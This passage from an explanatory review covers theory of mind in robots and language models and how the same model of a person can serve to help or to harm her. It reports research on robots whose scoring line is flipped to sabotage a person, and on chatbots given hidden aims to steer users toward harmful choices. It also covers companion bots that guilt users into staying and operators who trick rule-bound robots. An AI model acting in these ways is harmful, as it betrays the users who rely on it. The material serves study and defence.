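GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, did slightly better overall on these tests than GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026. Language models improved at almost everything else in those three years, so they probably got better at this too. The tests may not measure what has improved, or the format, which required a model to reply with the label of an answer, may have lowered the newer model's score.

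Scores also depend heavily on how researchers run a test. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.4% on SimpleToM in Gu and colleagues' study, 51.5% in Saxena and colleagues' and 65.3% in Chung and colleagues'. GPT-3.5 scored 24.4% in the first study and 55.2% in the third. Chung and colleagues used only some of the questions, which may explain part of the difference, but when results vary this much between studies, a gap of two or three points between models means little.

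Chung and colleagues did not test people. Doering and colleagues list FANToM and ToMBench among the tests on which earlier language models scored below humans. None of the comparisons in this section includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### When the model says it is 90% sure

A robot can cope with an imperfect model of people if it can tell when the model is likely to be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Chung and colleagues checked Jev's calibration using only answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90%.

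On a test called ToMATO, Jev was this confident about roughly 47% of the questions and got 1.8% of those wrong. On SimpleToM, it was this confident about a similar share but got 34.9% of them wrong. The error rate was 29.0% on OpenToM and below 10% on the other tests.

Such differences could change what Walter should do. In the earlier example, with 10 to gain or lose by pointing and a penalty of 1 for asking, Walter should point only if it was at least 90% sure that the woman wanted to win. Suppose Walter takes its confidence from a model like Jev, and in this setting the model is right as rarely as it was on SimpleToM, 65.1% of the time. Pointing is then worth

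0.651 × 10 − 0.349 × 10 = 3.0

and asking is worth

0.651 × 10 − 1 = 5.5

so Walter should have asked. If the model is as reliable as it was on ToMATO, pointing is worth 9.6 and asking 8.8. Walter can't tell these cases apart from the stated confidence. Somebody has to measure how often the model is right in the place where the robot will work.

Misleading explanations, such as those a swindler might offer at a gaming table, can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Chung and colleagues took 249 questions that Jev had previously answered correctly and asked them again, and Jev got 96.4% right. They then attached a reason to each of two answers but swapped the reasons, so that the argument for the right answer accompanied a wrong one and vice versa, and accuracy fell to 25.3%. Adding neutral text had no such effect.

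### Predicting feelings

Walter also has to predict how the woman will feel about losing. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested this with three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The versions were the "Split or Steal" game, a business deal and a commitment between partners in a relationship.

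The 432 descriptions all gave the result, but varied in whether the person considered it fair and whom she held responsible. Four fairly small models had to choose her most likely emotion from anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief. They chose the expected one between 52.0% and 57.9% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

The models also rated how strongly she would feel various emotions. Their ratings depended mainly on the result and its fairness, and little on who was to blame. Some models predicted strong anger whenever a description mentioned unfairness, whatever had happened.

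Yeo and Jaidka also ran the test in reverse, giving the models a person's emotion and asking what had happened. The models generally linked anger, disappointment and regret to the same result, in which the person cooperated and the other betrayed her. They rarely linked these emotions to mutual betrayal, although that is also a bad result.

If the woman loses, Walter would need to know whom she holds accountable. Telling her that the game was rigged may help if she blames herself for being foolish, but it could start a fight if she is already furious with the operator. She may also blame Walter for pointing too late. A robot that predicts only that she will be upset can't tell which response is appropriate.

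Yeo and Jaidka took the expected emotions from appraisal theory, so the scores measure agreement with the theory rather than with people's actual feelings. A better test would use the ratings that human observers have already given players of "Split or Steal". Jev scored 84.8% on the emotion questions in Chung and colleagues' collection, and the best language model scored 79.7%. These results are more encouraging, but the questions were different and again came from written tests.

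### Predicting a move and failing to use it

All the tests so far ask questions about characters in a text. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests miss the most important ability, adapting to a partner. The paper calls predicting someone's behaviour "literal" theory of mind and responding well to it "functional" theory of mind. The two usually go together in people, so psychologists can test one and assume the other. The paper shows that this assumption fails for language models.

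The researchers had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays Rock, a player who notices can win nearly every round by playing Paper, while a player who moves at random will average 0. They also separately asked each model to predict the partner's next move.

| Player | Correct predictions | Average score per round |
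| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple program that keeps a table of past moves | 97.4% | 0.92 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.03 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7% | 0.93 |

Llama-2 could predict the partner almost perfectly but played hardly better than at random. In early experiments, the models tended to play all three moves about equally often, which is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent but a poor one against this partner. A later model, Llama-3 70B, did better, but it averaged only 0.76 even when the researchers told it the partner's next move.

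DeepSeek-R1, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, showed the opposite pattern, winning nearly every round although its predictions were often wrong. But its average fell to about 0.09 against a partner that reacted to its moves. A woman who responds to Walter's pointing is more like the partner that reacted.

These models are old, and a game with three moves is much simpler than a household. But the experiment shows that a designer can't assume that a robot will act on its predictions just because they are good, or that its predictions are sound just because it plays well. If a robot explains a good decision by describing what it expected someone to do, that explanation could be false.

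### Choosing a word together

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a game in which two players must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a job. If one is a baker and the other a sailor, the words might be "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "house". "Bread" suits the baker, "anchor" suits the sailor, "salt" relates to both, and "house" is a common word unrelated to either.

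The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's jobs, they should choose "salt".
- If the baker knows that the other player is a sailor, but the sailor knows nothing about the baker, they should choose "anchor".
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "house".

In the second case, the baker has to allow for the sailor's ignorance, and the sailor has to expect the baker to do so. Both players know who has been told what.

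Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly all its games of the first two kinds. Most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20–30% of games of the second kind, often because the player who knew both jobs chose its own word or the shared one. When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly without that instruction.

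This is closer to Walter's task than a question about Mary is, because a player has to use what it knows about its partner and, in the second case, ignore what only it knows. But there were only ten sets of jobs and words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated them, which may have given it an advantage. All the players were language models, and people might choose differently, particularly when neither player has any information, since "house" is the best answer only if the other player reasons the same way.

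### Helping in a simulated house

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of language models in a simulated household. Each member could enter only some rooms, had some private information, and could send only a few messages. In a typical task, one member knows which cabinet an object belongs in and another can put it there. The researchers first checked that a team could finish each task when every member had all the information, so a failure was unlikely to come from trouble with moving around or handling objects.

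At the end, each member also answered questions about what the others knew. There were 150 standard tasks and 150 hard ones. Seven leading models of the time took part, including GPT-5.4, and the figures below are averages across all seven.

| Set of tasks | Tasks completed | Belief questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Hard | 5.2% | 45.0% |

No model completed any hard task in all three of its attempts. Juneja and colleagues emphasise the gap in the second row, where models could often answer questions about what a partner knew but couldn't use that information. The first row shows no such gap, and its best two models scored higher on completing tasks than on answering questions. The gap is probably real, but the hard set exaggerates it, because the researchers generated that set mainly from examples of tasks that leading models had failed, which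 made low completion rates likely.

The failures may be more useful to a robot designer than the percentages. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of them and traced 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, a team member revealed which cabinet was right only after its partners had put the object on the wrong one. In another, a member kept asking a partner to do something in a room that the partner couldn't enter. Walter would make the first mistake if it correctly worked out that the woman was wrong about the ball but pointed only after she had lifted the cup.

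### Robots and real people

The partners in these last three studies were programs. The experiments with people described earlier were mostly small or took place on a screen, and modelling the person's goals or beliefs helped only slightly in the building task and the card-sorting lessons. None of this shows that a robot with better theory of mind helps people much more in ordinary life.

A more useful trial would put a robot like Walter beside real players, some mistaken about the ball and others losing on purpose. The experimenters could compare it with an otherwise identical robot that had no model of people's beliefs. They would need to count how often each robot helped in time, how often it interfered with someone who knew what she was doing, and how often it was right when it was confident.

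Such a trial should also follow the same people for a while. In the workshop volume that Alon and colleagues edited, the organisers report a talk in which the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and argued that the core of theory of mind is recognising a person's traits across situations. Most written tests describe a character for only a few sentences, so a model never has to learn, for instance, that she always hides her disappointment.

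In the same volume, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe SAMI, an AI agent that has dealt with real users for years. SAMI suggests possible friends to students on an online master's course at Georgia Tech, based on what they write about themselves. It has served more than 11,000 users, who often ask it to correct what it has recorded about them. For example, a student might write that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI might record Seoul as her current location.

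Kim and colleagues' new design gives SAMI a description of its own steps. When the student objects, SAMI finds the step that went wrong, changes the record and tells her what it did. Walter could use a similar design after misreading the woman's intentions. But although SAMI can easily suggest another friend, Walter can't give the woman her money back.

Robot tests also tend to measure whether the robot completed its task. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Factors* that such measures overlook how people think and interact. For example, a robot could deliver every cup of tea on time and still startle the person each time it came through the door. The paper treats inferring what people think or feel, predicting what they will do, and deciding how to intervene as separate parts of a robot's design. This fits the evidence that a system can be good at one of these and bad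 at another.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a humanlike body leads people to expect humanlike understanding, even when the robot lacks it. If Walter looks at the woman, nods and raises an arm, she may assume it has understood what she wants and follow its advice more readily than its track record justifies.

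## How the same model can be used against the person

Anyone who controls Walter could exploit the woman's trust in it. Vanderelst and Winfield tested how much work it would take to make the helper act against her. After the helping experiment, they ran two more with the same Nao robots and code, changing only the line that combines the predicted results into a single score.

### Changing one line

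In the helping robot, that line counts only the person's result. For the second experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield changed it to count only the robot's own result, which made the robot a competitor. It walked to the correct button whatever the proxy human did, blocking the proxy's way if the proxy was heading there too and letting the proxy lose if it was heading for the wrong button.

In the third experiment, the person's result had a minus sign in front of it, so the robot preferred whatever was worst for her. When the proxy set off for the correct button, the robot pointed at the wrong one, and the proxy switched and lost. When the proxy was already heading for the wrong button, the robot did nothing. As before, the paper shows three runs of each case.

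The table shows one set of predictions scored in all three ways. The correct button is 2 m to the right of the wrong one, and the proxy is heading for the correct one. The robot starts 0.6 m from the wrong button and could reach either button before the proxy.

| Robot's action | Predicted result | Helper's score | Competitor's score | Aggressor's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | She wins | 1.000 | 0.971 | −1.000 |
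| Walk to the left button | She wins, the robot loses | 1.000 | 0.076 | −1.000 |
| Walk to the right button | The robot wins and blocks her | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| Point left | She loses | 0.076 | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| Point right | She wins | 1.000 | 0.971 | −1.000 |

The helper avoids pointing left, the competitor walks to the right button, and the aggressor points left. All three use the same predictions.

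The competitor uses very little of what the robot knows about her. It needs only the location of the correct button and a forecast of her path, to predict where they would collide. The aggressor also relies on her going where the robot points. Vanderelst and Winfield stress that this robot gains nothing for itself or its maker. In a real shell game, though, the operator keeps whatever the player loses, so a swindler who got control of Walter would want this line of code.

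He would also benefit from Walter's good record. Suppose again that she stands to win or lose 10 and follows Walter's pointing with probability *p*, but this time she is already heading for the right cup. If Walter points at the wrong one, her expected result falls from 10 to 10 − 20*p*, which is −8 if *p* is 0.9 and +6 if *p* is 0.2. Each round in which Walter helps her is likely to raise *p*, and with it the amount that somebody could later make her lose.

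### Does building a helper make a cheat easier to build?

Vanderelst and Winfield draw a general conclusion from the experiments. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To help someone, a robot must be able to predict what she will do and know what would hurt her.
2. A robot needs the same abilities to hurt her effectively.
3. Only a small change in how the robot scores outcomes separates the two.
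4. Building ethical robots therefore makes unethical ones easier to build.

Vanderelst and Winfield worded their conclusion as "necessarily facilitates" in the 2016 version of the paper and "inevitably enables" in the 2018 version. They call the result "hardly surprising", and it is beyond dispute as a claim about their own code.

The experiments support the conclusion less than they seem to. Anyone able to edit the scoring line could also have deleted the whole Ethical Layer and written "point at the wrong button". The robot already had the right answer, so that instruction would have produced the aggressor's behaviour without any prediction. Harming the proxy in this arena therefore required less modelling than helping it.

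A model would matter more in more complicated settings, but most useful knowledge about people can also be used to harm them. A doctor who knows which dose of a drug heals also has a good idea of which dose kills. Few people would give up medicine for that reason, because the knowledge does far more good than harm and poisoners could find it elsewhere. So it matters whether a dishonest designer could get the model even if nobody built ethical robots.

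General knowledge about people that can be used against them would surely exist without any work on machine ethics. A swindler at a gambling table already knows that players trust their eyes and hate to walk away after a loss. Companies already study what makes customers buy. Even a driverless car with no explicit ethics has to predict where pedestrians will go so that it doesn't hit them.

Knowledge of one particular woman is different because a stranger would have great difficulty collecting it. After a year in her home, Walter might know what she is afraid of, how she behaves when she is lonely, and how many losses it takes before she stops. A robot that learns individual preferences in order to help therefore creates information worth stealing, a risk that goes beyond the general point that knowledge can be used to help or to harm.

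### Winfield's change of mind

The 2016 version still advocated ethical robots, on condition that laws kept people from misusing them. By February 2018 Winfield had changed his mind. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he recalled having thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, and added: "Now I'm not so sure." He described three risks:

- A manufacturer might hide unethical behaviour in its robots to exploit naive or vulnerable users. Winfield compares this with Volkswagen, which cheated in emissions tests.
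- A user or a support engineer might choose bad ethics settings, by mistake or on purpose.
- Hackers might change the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons.

Winfield considers the third the most serious. Hackers can attack ordinary cars too, but he thinks ethical ones are "uniquely vulnerable" because a small number of rules governs everything they do. This argument about program design seems stronger than the one about knowledge, because retraining a whole neural network would take an attacker far more work than inserting a minus sign.

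Engineers can also do something about this point by spreading the checks over several components or making the rules hard to access. Winfield's doubts were mainly about machines such as driverless cars, where one bad decision can kill, and he continued to recommend internal simulations for social robots.

### Understanding a feeling and being moved by it

Most people who can tell that something would hurt a friend are also reluctant to do it, but it is possible to recognise the hurt without being reluctant to cause it. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it.

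*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies did about as well as the comparison group at working out what other people were thinking, but they reported less empathy for victims of aggression. Autistic boys found it harder to work out what others were thinking, but reported as much empathy for victims as the comparison group did.

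Some people may also be able to strengthen their response to what others feel. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2013) scanned offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands touching each other, sometimes painfully. Brain regions involved in their own sensations and actions responded less than in other men. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. This result fits the idea that a person can have an ability and rarely use it, although brain activity alone doesn't show concern for someone.

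In Vanderelst and Winfield's robots, the understanding is in the prediction code, and whatever corresponds to caring is in the scoring line. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related point about care robots, which carry out care tasks without caring for the patient as a human would. Better predictions therefore don't ensure that a robot will use them kindly, since the equations that predict a gambler's disappointment could be used to maximise it as well as to reduce it.

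A human helper is a little safer than a robot, because nobody can reverse a friend's concern by editing one line of code. A swindler can bribe a human assistant, but he has to overcome any reluctance she feels.

### Does knowing someone make her easier to persuade?

Most of the recent evidence on using a model of a person against her comes from AI chat systems. Unlike robots, these systems can't point at objects, but researchers can easily give them information about someone and measure the difference it makes.

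In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. If half the opponents would have moved after debating a human, about 64% would have moved after debating GPT-4. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), GPT-4 without the facts did not significantly outperform humans. This suggests the facts helped, but the 81.7% compares GPT-4 with humans, so it doesn't measure how much they added.

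Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much personal information adds to a language model's persuasiveness and found a very small effect. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with the model's position before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information: putting it in the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and using it to select the most promising reply. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point.

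Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

This is the best evidence available, and it suggests that a political campaign gains little from knowing each voter. It is less reassuring about a household robot, which could know more about a person and talk with them for longer. The models knew a participant's age, politics and opinion on the issue, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. There are few other experiments to draw on. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

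Using a mistaken model of someone can also be worse than using no model. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), charity appeals written for the recipient raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for a different sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuader needs to know what someone believes and wants. The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target knew only some of the proposals' effects. Revealing two particular facts would make the persuader's proposal look best, but revealing everything would favour a different one. The persuader therefore needed to know what the target knew and valued, and either saw this information on the screen or had to work it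 out.

The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. Later targets were people, who either followed values the researchers had assigned or acted on their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, information hidden | o3, information shown | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
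| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with her own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the target was a program, OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance unless it was shown what the target knew and wanted, because it asked too few questions and revealed too much information. When the targets were people, o3 often succeeded without being shown this, so a dishonest designer can do a lot of harm with hardly any model of the victim.

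The bottom row suggests that such a model would still help, since o3's success rate more than doubled when it was given the person's answers to a survey about her values. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore and colleagues included games they had originally excluded. If the effect is real, the danger lies mostly in profiles that somebody else has already compiled, and a helpful robot compiles one as part of its job.

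Developers can also add the missing ability. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained small language models to persuade, then added one component that anticipated the target's objections and another that estimated how strongly the target held each of them. The average shift in agreement rose from 14.6 to 17.5 points for one model and from 21.8 to 24.4 for another. The targets were also language models, and against one of them the first persuader did worse with the additions than without. It may have learned more about the habits of the target it trained against than about persuasion in general.

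Robots can observe things that people never mention. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before they learned about this, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, people moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% without.

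These effects are large for such a small study, and the data may not explain all of them. When the chatbot received the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and it asked fewer questions. A chatbot with those instructions but no data would have been a useful comparison. The advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers told participants about the sensing, but they always did this halfway through, so boredom or practice could also explain the drop.

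### Giving the system a hidden aim

Someone can turn a language model against its user by adding a sentence to instructions the user doesn't see, without editing a formula. The sentence has the same effect as the minus sign.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people talked to an assistant that tried to help them, and others to one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. In the personal conflicts, 42.3% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option when the assistant had the hidden aim, compared with 12.8% when it tried to help. For purchases, the shares were 61.4% and 28.3%.

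A third assistant had the same hidden aim as the second, plus a list of psychological tactics, but did no more harm. Most people found all three assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed purchases with the second. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant is acting in the user's interest.

A much larger study used small amounts of real money. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden aim and was told either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive. The table shows how many of the people who initially disagreed with the cards or the model came to agree.

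| Subject | Cards | Hidden aim only | Hidden aim and tactics | Odds ratio, tactics against cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean the model and the cards worked equally well. People were also more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen investments after talking to the manipulative model (62%, against 52% with the cards). No group talked to an honest model, so some of the difference may come from having a conversation, whatever its purpose.

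Manipulative tactics added little to the model's influence, except on health. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not, but about as many people changed their minds in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A monitor that looked only for these tactics would therefore miss much of the model's influence.

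Sellers have an obvious reason to use hidden aims. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, some with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. The promotion changed which books people chose, but not how willing they were to keep their book rather than take a dollar. If Walter steered someone towards a sponsor's tea, they might like it well enough and never notice the steering.

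Commercial systems can also exploit a prediction of what someone is about to do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies from companion chatbots to simulated users who were saying goodbye. Some chatbots implied that they would be hurt if the user left, pressed the user to answer a question, or ignored the farewell. Walter could use a prediction that the woman is about to leave the gaming table to fetch her coat, but the operator could use it to offer her one more round.

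### Deceiving someone for her own good

A robot might also mislead someone without meaning her harm. If the woman distrusts Walter, it might point at the wrong cup so that she chooses the right one. The grandmother who loses to her grandson on purpose deceives him with similar intentions, and few people would object.

Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts about two situations. In one, an older adult gets frustrated while learning to sort pills, and a helper could deceive them to keep them engaged. In the other, a child gets frustrated while losing at Connect Four, and the other player could play badly on purpose or let the child cheat.

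When the older adult got half the pills wrong and the child lost five games in a row, the public was significantly stricter about deception over the pills than over the game. When each made only one mistake, the difference just missed significance (*p* = 0.055). The experts judged each case by the standards of five ethical theories. In the more serious case, their judgments under four of the theories followed the same pattern as the public's, though there were few experts and many of their answers were "uncertain". The survey compares the two situations, so it doesn't show that most people would accept deception in the game.

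The public's distinction makes sense, because a child who wrongly thinks he is good at Connect Four will come to little harm, but someone who wrongly thinks she can sort her pills may take the wrong ones.

Dementia care is harder because the truth can cause repeated distress. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review, reports that people sometimes consider a lie that benefits the patient more ethical than honesty, and that someone other than the patient commonly makes this decision. It would be better to ask people early in the illness what they would want a robot to tell them later. Their answers would not settle every case, but they would give the robot more guidance than its own estimate of what will keep them calm.

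A robot should also be allowed to deceive only in narrow cases. If it may lie whenever it predicts a good result, it relies completely on that prediction, and the woman loses her main way of checking it.

### Protecting the robot's rules and data

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting the ethical rules, or having the robot check them against a secure server before it acts. In the 2016 version of their paper, a failed check would disable the whole robot. In the 2018 version, it would turn off only the ethical rules, and the robot would keep operating.

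Neither shutting down nor carrying on without ethics is right for every robot that loses its connection. Walter can safely shut down at a gaming table, but a nursing robot can't while it is lifting a patient. A robot that carries on may stop protecting someone who has come to rely on it. An attacker could cause either failure by blocking the connection. A safer design would give each robot a simple fallback, such as putting the patient down gently and calling a nurse.

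Checking the robot's rules does not protect its information either. If a hacker tells Walter that the ball is under the left cup when it is under the right one, Walter will apply a genuine ethical rule and steer the woman to the wrong cup. A manufacturer that wants to exploit its customers can also approve its own bad rules. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that no technical step would prevent this, and that determined hackers might steal the keys.

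Engineers could also limit what the robot is able to do. The helper in the experiment always had "point at the wrong button" on its list of actions, although it never needed it. If a separate, protected component removed that action, then even with a minus sign in the scoring line, the robot in the first table would find no action that hurt the proxy and would leave it alone. This only works when engineers can identify the harmful actions in advance, which is much easier for two buttons than for conversation.

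Limiting what a robot infers and stores protects against a different danger, the theft or sale of what it has learned. Walter could keep the instruction "don't help me gamble" and delete the record of the months of losses that led to it. It could use her expression to decide whether to comfort her, then discard the image. Wei and colleagues want people to be able to inspect how a system adapts to their bodies, and to choose a mode in which it actually receives no data about them. These limits would make Walter a slightly worse helper, since it would have to ask about some things it could have remembered. They would not have stopped the aggressor, which needed only her direction of travel and her willingness to follow.

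People can also learn to protect themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had played the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI system. If 50% would have been persuaded without the training, about 37% would be persuaded with it. Persuasion fell in every scenario, including a hotel recommendation that the researchers classed as ethical, so the training may also make people less likely to take good advice.

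*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes that a third party oversee the conversation. It tests the idea with AI advisers that try, for example, to make someone hire the weaker of two candidates. A warden for Walter would have to come from a different company than the robot, or one dishonest manufacturer could corrupt both.

### Laws and standards

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulating people through subliminal techniques or by exploiting their vulnerabilities, but only when this causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm", as Akbulut and colleagues point out. A robot that tricked the woman out of a month's rent might well meet that condition, but one that tricked her out of a coin probably would not, even if it did the same to a million other people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation also wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, regardless of what they lose.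 A test based on this would catch more cases, and catch them earlier, but would be harder for courts to apply.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to simplify the Act and delay its rules for high-risk systems, but left these two bans in place.

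The ban on inferring emotions would give the woman little protection, because she is neither at work nor at school. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban would therefore still allow an office robot to predict an employee's disappointment from the bonus she expected and the one she got, as the equations for gamblers do. It is hard to ban such predictions without also banning ordinary tact, since any assistant that breaks bad news carefully makes a similar one.

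Two standards cover more of Walter's behaviour but are voluntary. Designers who follow BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, look for ethical hazards, including deception, as they already do for physical ones. IEEE 7014, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2024, deals with "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, interpret or respond to people's emotions. Vanderelst and Winfield expected standards to encourage manufacturers to behave well, but this seems likely to work only for manufacturers that already want to.

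A buyer or regulator could strengthen such standards by requiring evidence from tests. One useful test would pair the finished robot with people whose interests conflict with its maker's, and compare their choices with those of people who had an honest adviser or no adviser.

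## Whether ethical behaviour requires a model of minds

A robot with no model of the woman would give a swindler much less to exploit. Whether it could still behave ethically depends on an argument that the shell game makes look obvious:

1. To act ethically, a robot must foresee how its actions will affect people.
2. Those effects depend on what people will do and what they value.
3. To foresee what people will do and what they value, a robot must attribute mental states to them, such as goals, beliefs and preferences.
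4. Acting ethically therefore requires theory of mind.

On this argument, a robot needs a model of minds to act ethically, but having one is not enough, since the robot that pointed the proxy human to the wrong button predicted its actions as well as the helper did. Critics can dispute every premise. A robot that follows fixed rules might not need to foresee anything, some harms are the same whatever the victim thinks, and a robot may be able to anticipate people without attributing mental states to them.

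### Good behaviour by rule

Many machines protect people without predicting anything about them. A lawnmower can stop its blade whenever someone lifts the machine, whatever that person is trying to do. Such machines fit the category of "implicit" ethical agents in a 2006 classification by the philosopher James Moor, summarised in *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020). Implicit agents have no ethics written into their software, whereas "explicit" ones work from moral principles in their programming.

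The designer of a lawnmower has to foresee that people will put their hands near the blade, so the lawnmower doesn't have to. Foreseeing such dangers is much harder for the designer of a robot that takes orders, because people can order almost anything. Scheutz (2016), in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, imagines a forgetful owner who tells a robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer, and a preschooler who tells one to throw a ball out of the window. Washing clothes breaks no rule, but the owner would withdraw the order if she remembered that they were clean.

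Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, uses a thought experiment to show how a robot with only one rule can go wrong. The robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans and must never knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is away, and the operator owns the rest. Briggs made the rule this simple so that any mistake must come from the information the robot applies it to, not from the moral reasoning.

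The first version, M1, refuses an order to knock down the red tower. But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because nobody has programmed it to infer that driving forward will knock them over. A programmer can add that inference, but the operator can then hide the red tower behind another one, or have the robot topple a neighbouring tower onto it. If the robot can also repaint towers, the operator might have it paint the red one green first.

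This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without going through all of them. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with three robots. One overlooked a basic implication of its action, the next got stuck drawing irrelevant conclusions, and the last got stuck listing the conclusions it had decided to ignore. Briggs points out that a military robot could spend so long checking for millions of possible tricks that it failed to defend anyone.

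Briggs suggests that a robot could save effort by estimating how far it can trust each operator, and checking orders more thoroughly when trust is low. Such an estimate would already be a crude model of a person. But M1 made a mistake about cans, which a better model of how things fall would have prevented.

### Mistakes and bad intent

The later versions can predict the effects of their movements, but fail because of how they treat what the operator tells them. GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", accepts everything the operator says. When the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, it knocks the tower down. GI-2 goes by its sensors when they contradict the operator, so this trick no longer works. The operator then claims that the owner has given the red tower away. No sensor can check this, so GI-2 knocks the tower down too.

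GI/PS-1, which is also a "paranoid skeptic", stops believing anything the operator says after a forbidden order. The operator can't fool it, but honest users soon complain. One forgot which tower was which, accidentally gave a forbidden order, and could not explain the mistake because the robot no longer believed anything they said.

To tell such a mistake from bad intent, the robot has to establish three facts:

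- the operator knows that it is wrong to knock down other people's towers;
- the operator realises that this order will destroy such a tower;
- knowing both, the operator still wants the robot to do it.

All three are about the operator's mind. The robot can learn something about them by objecting that it will hit the red tower if it goes straight, since an honest operator will probably apologise. Briggs offers no complete solution, because the robot would have to judge a person's trustworthiness partly from what that person says.

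Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 people who give a forbidden order means harm. GI/PS-1 would then shut out 19 honest people for every malicious one. Now suppose that the robot explains its objection instead, and that 80% of the malicious people and 10% of the honest ones repeat the order. The honest ones may have misheard or may think that the robot has the wrong tower. Someone who repeats the order is then about 30% likely to mean harm, so the robot would still be wrong to assume malice.

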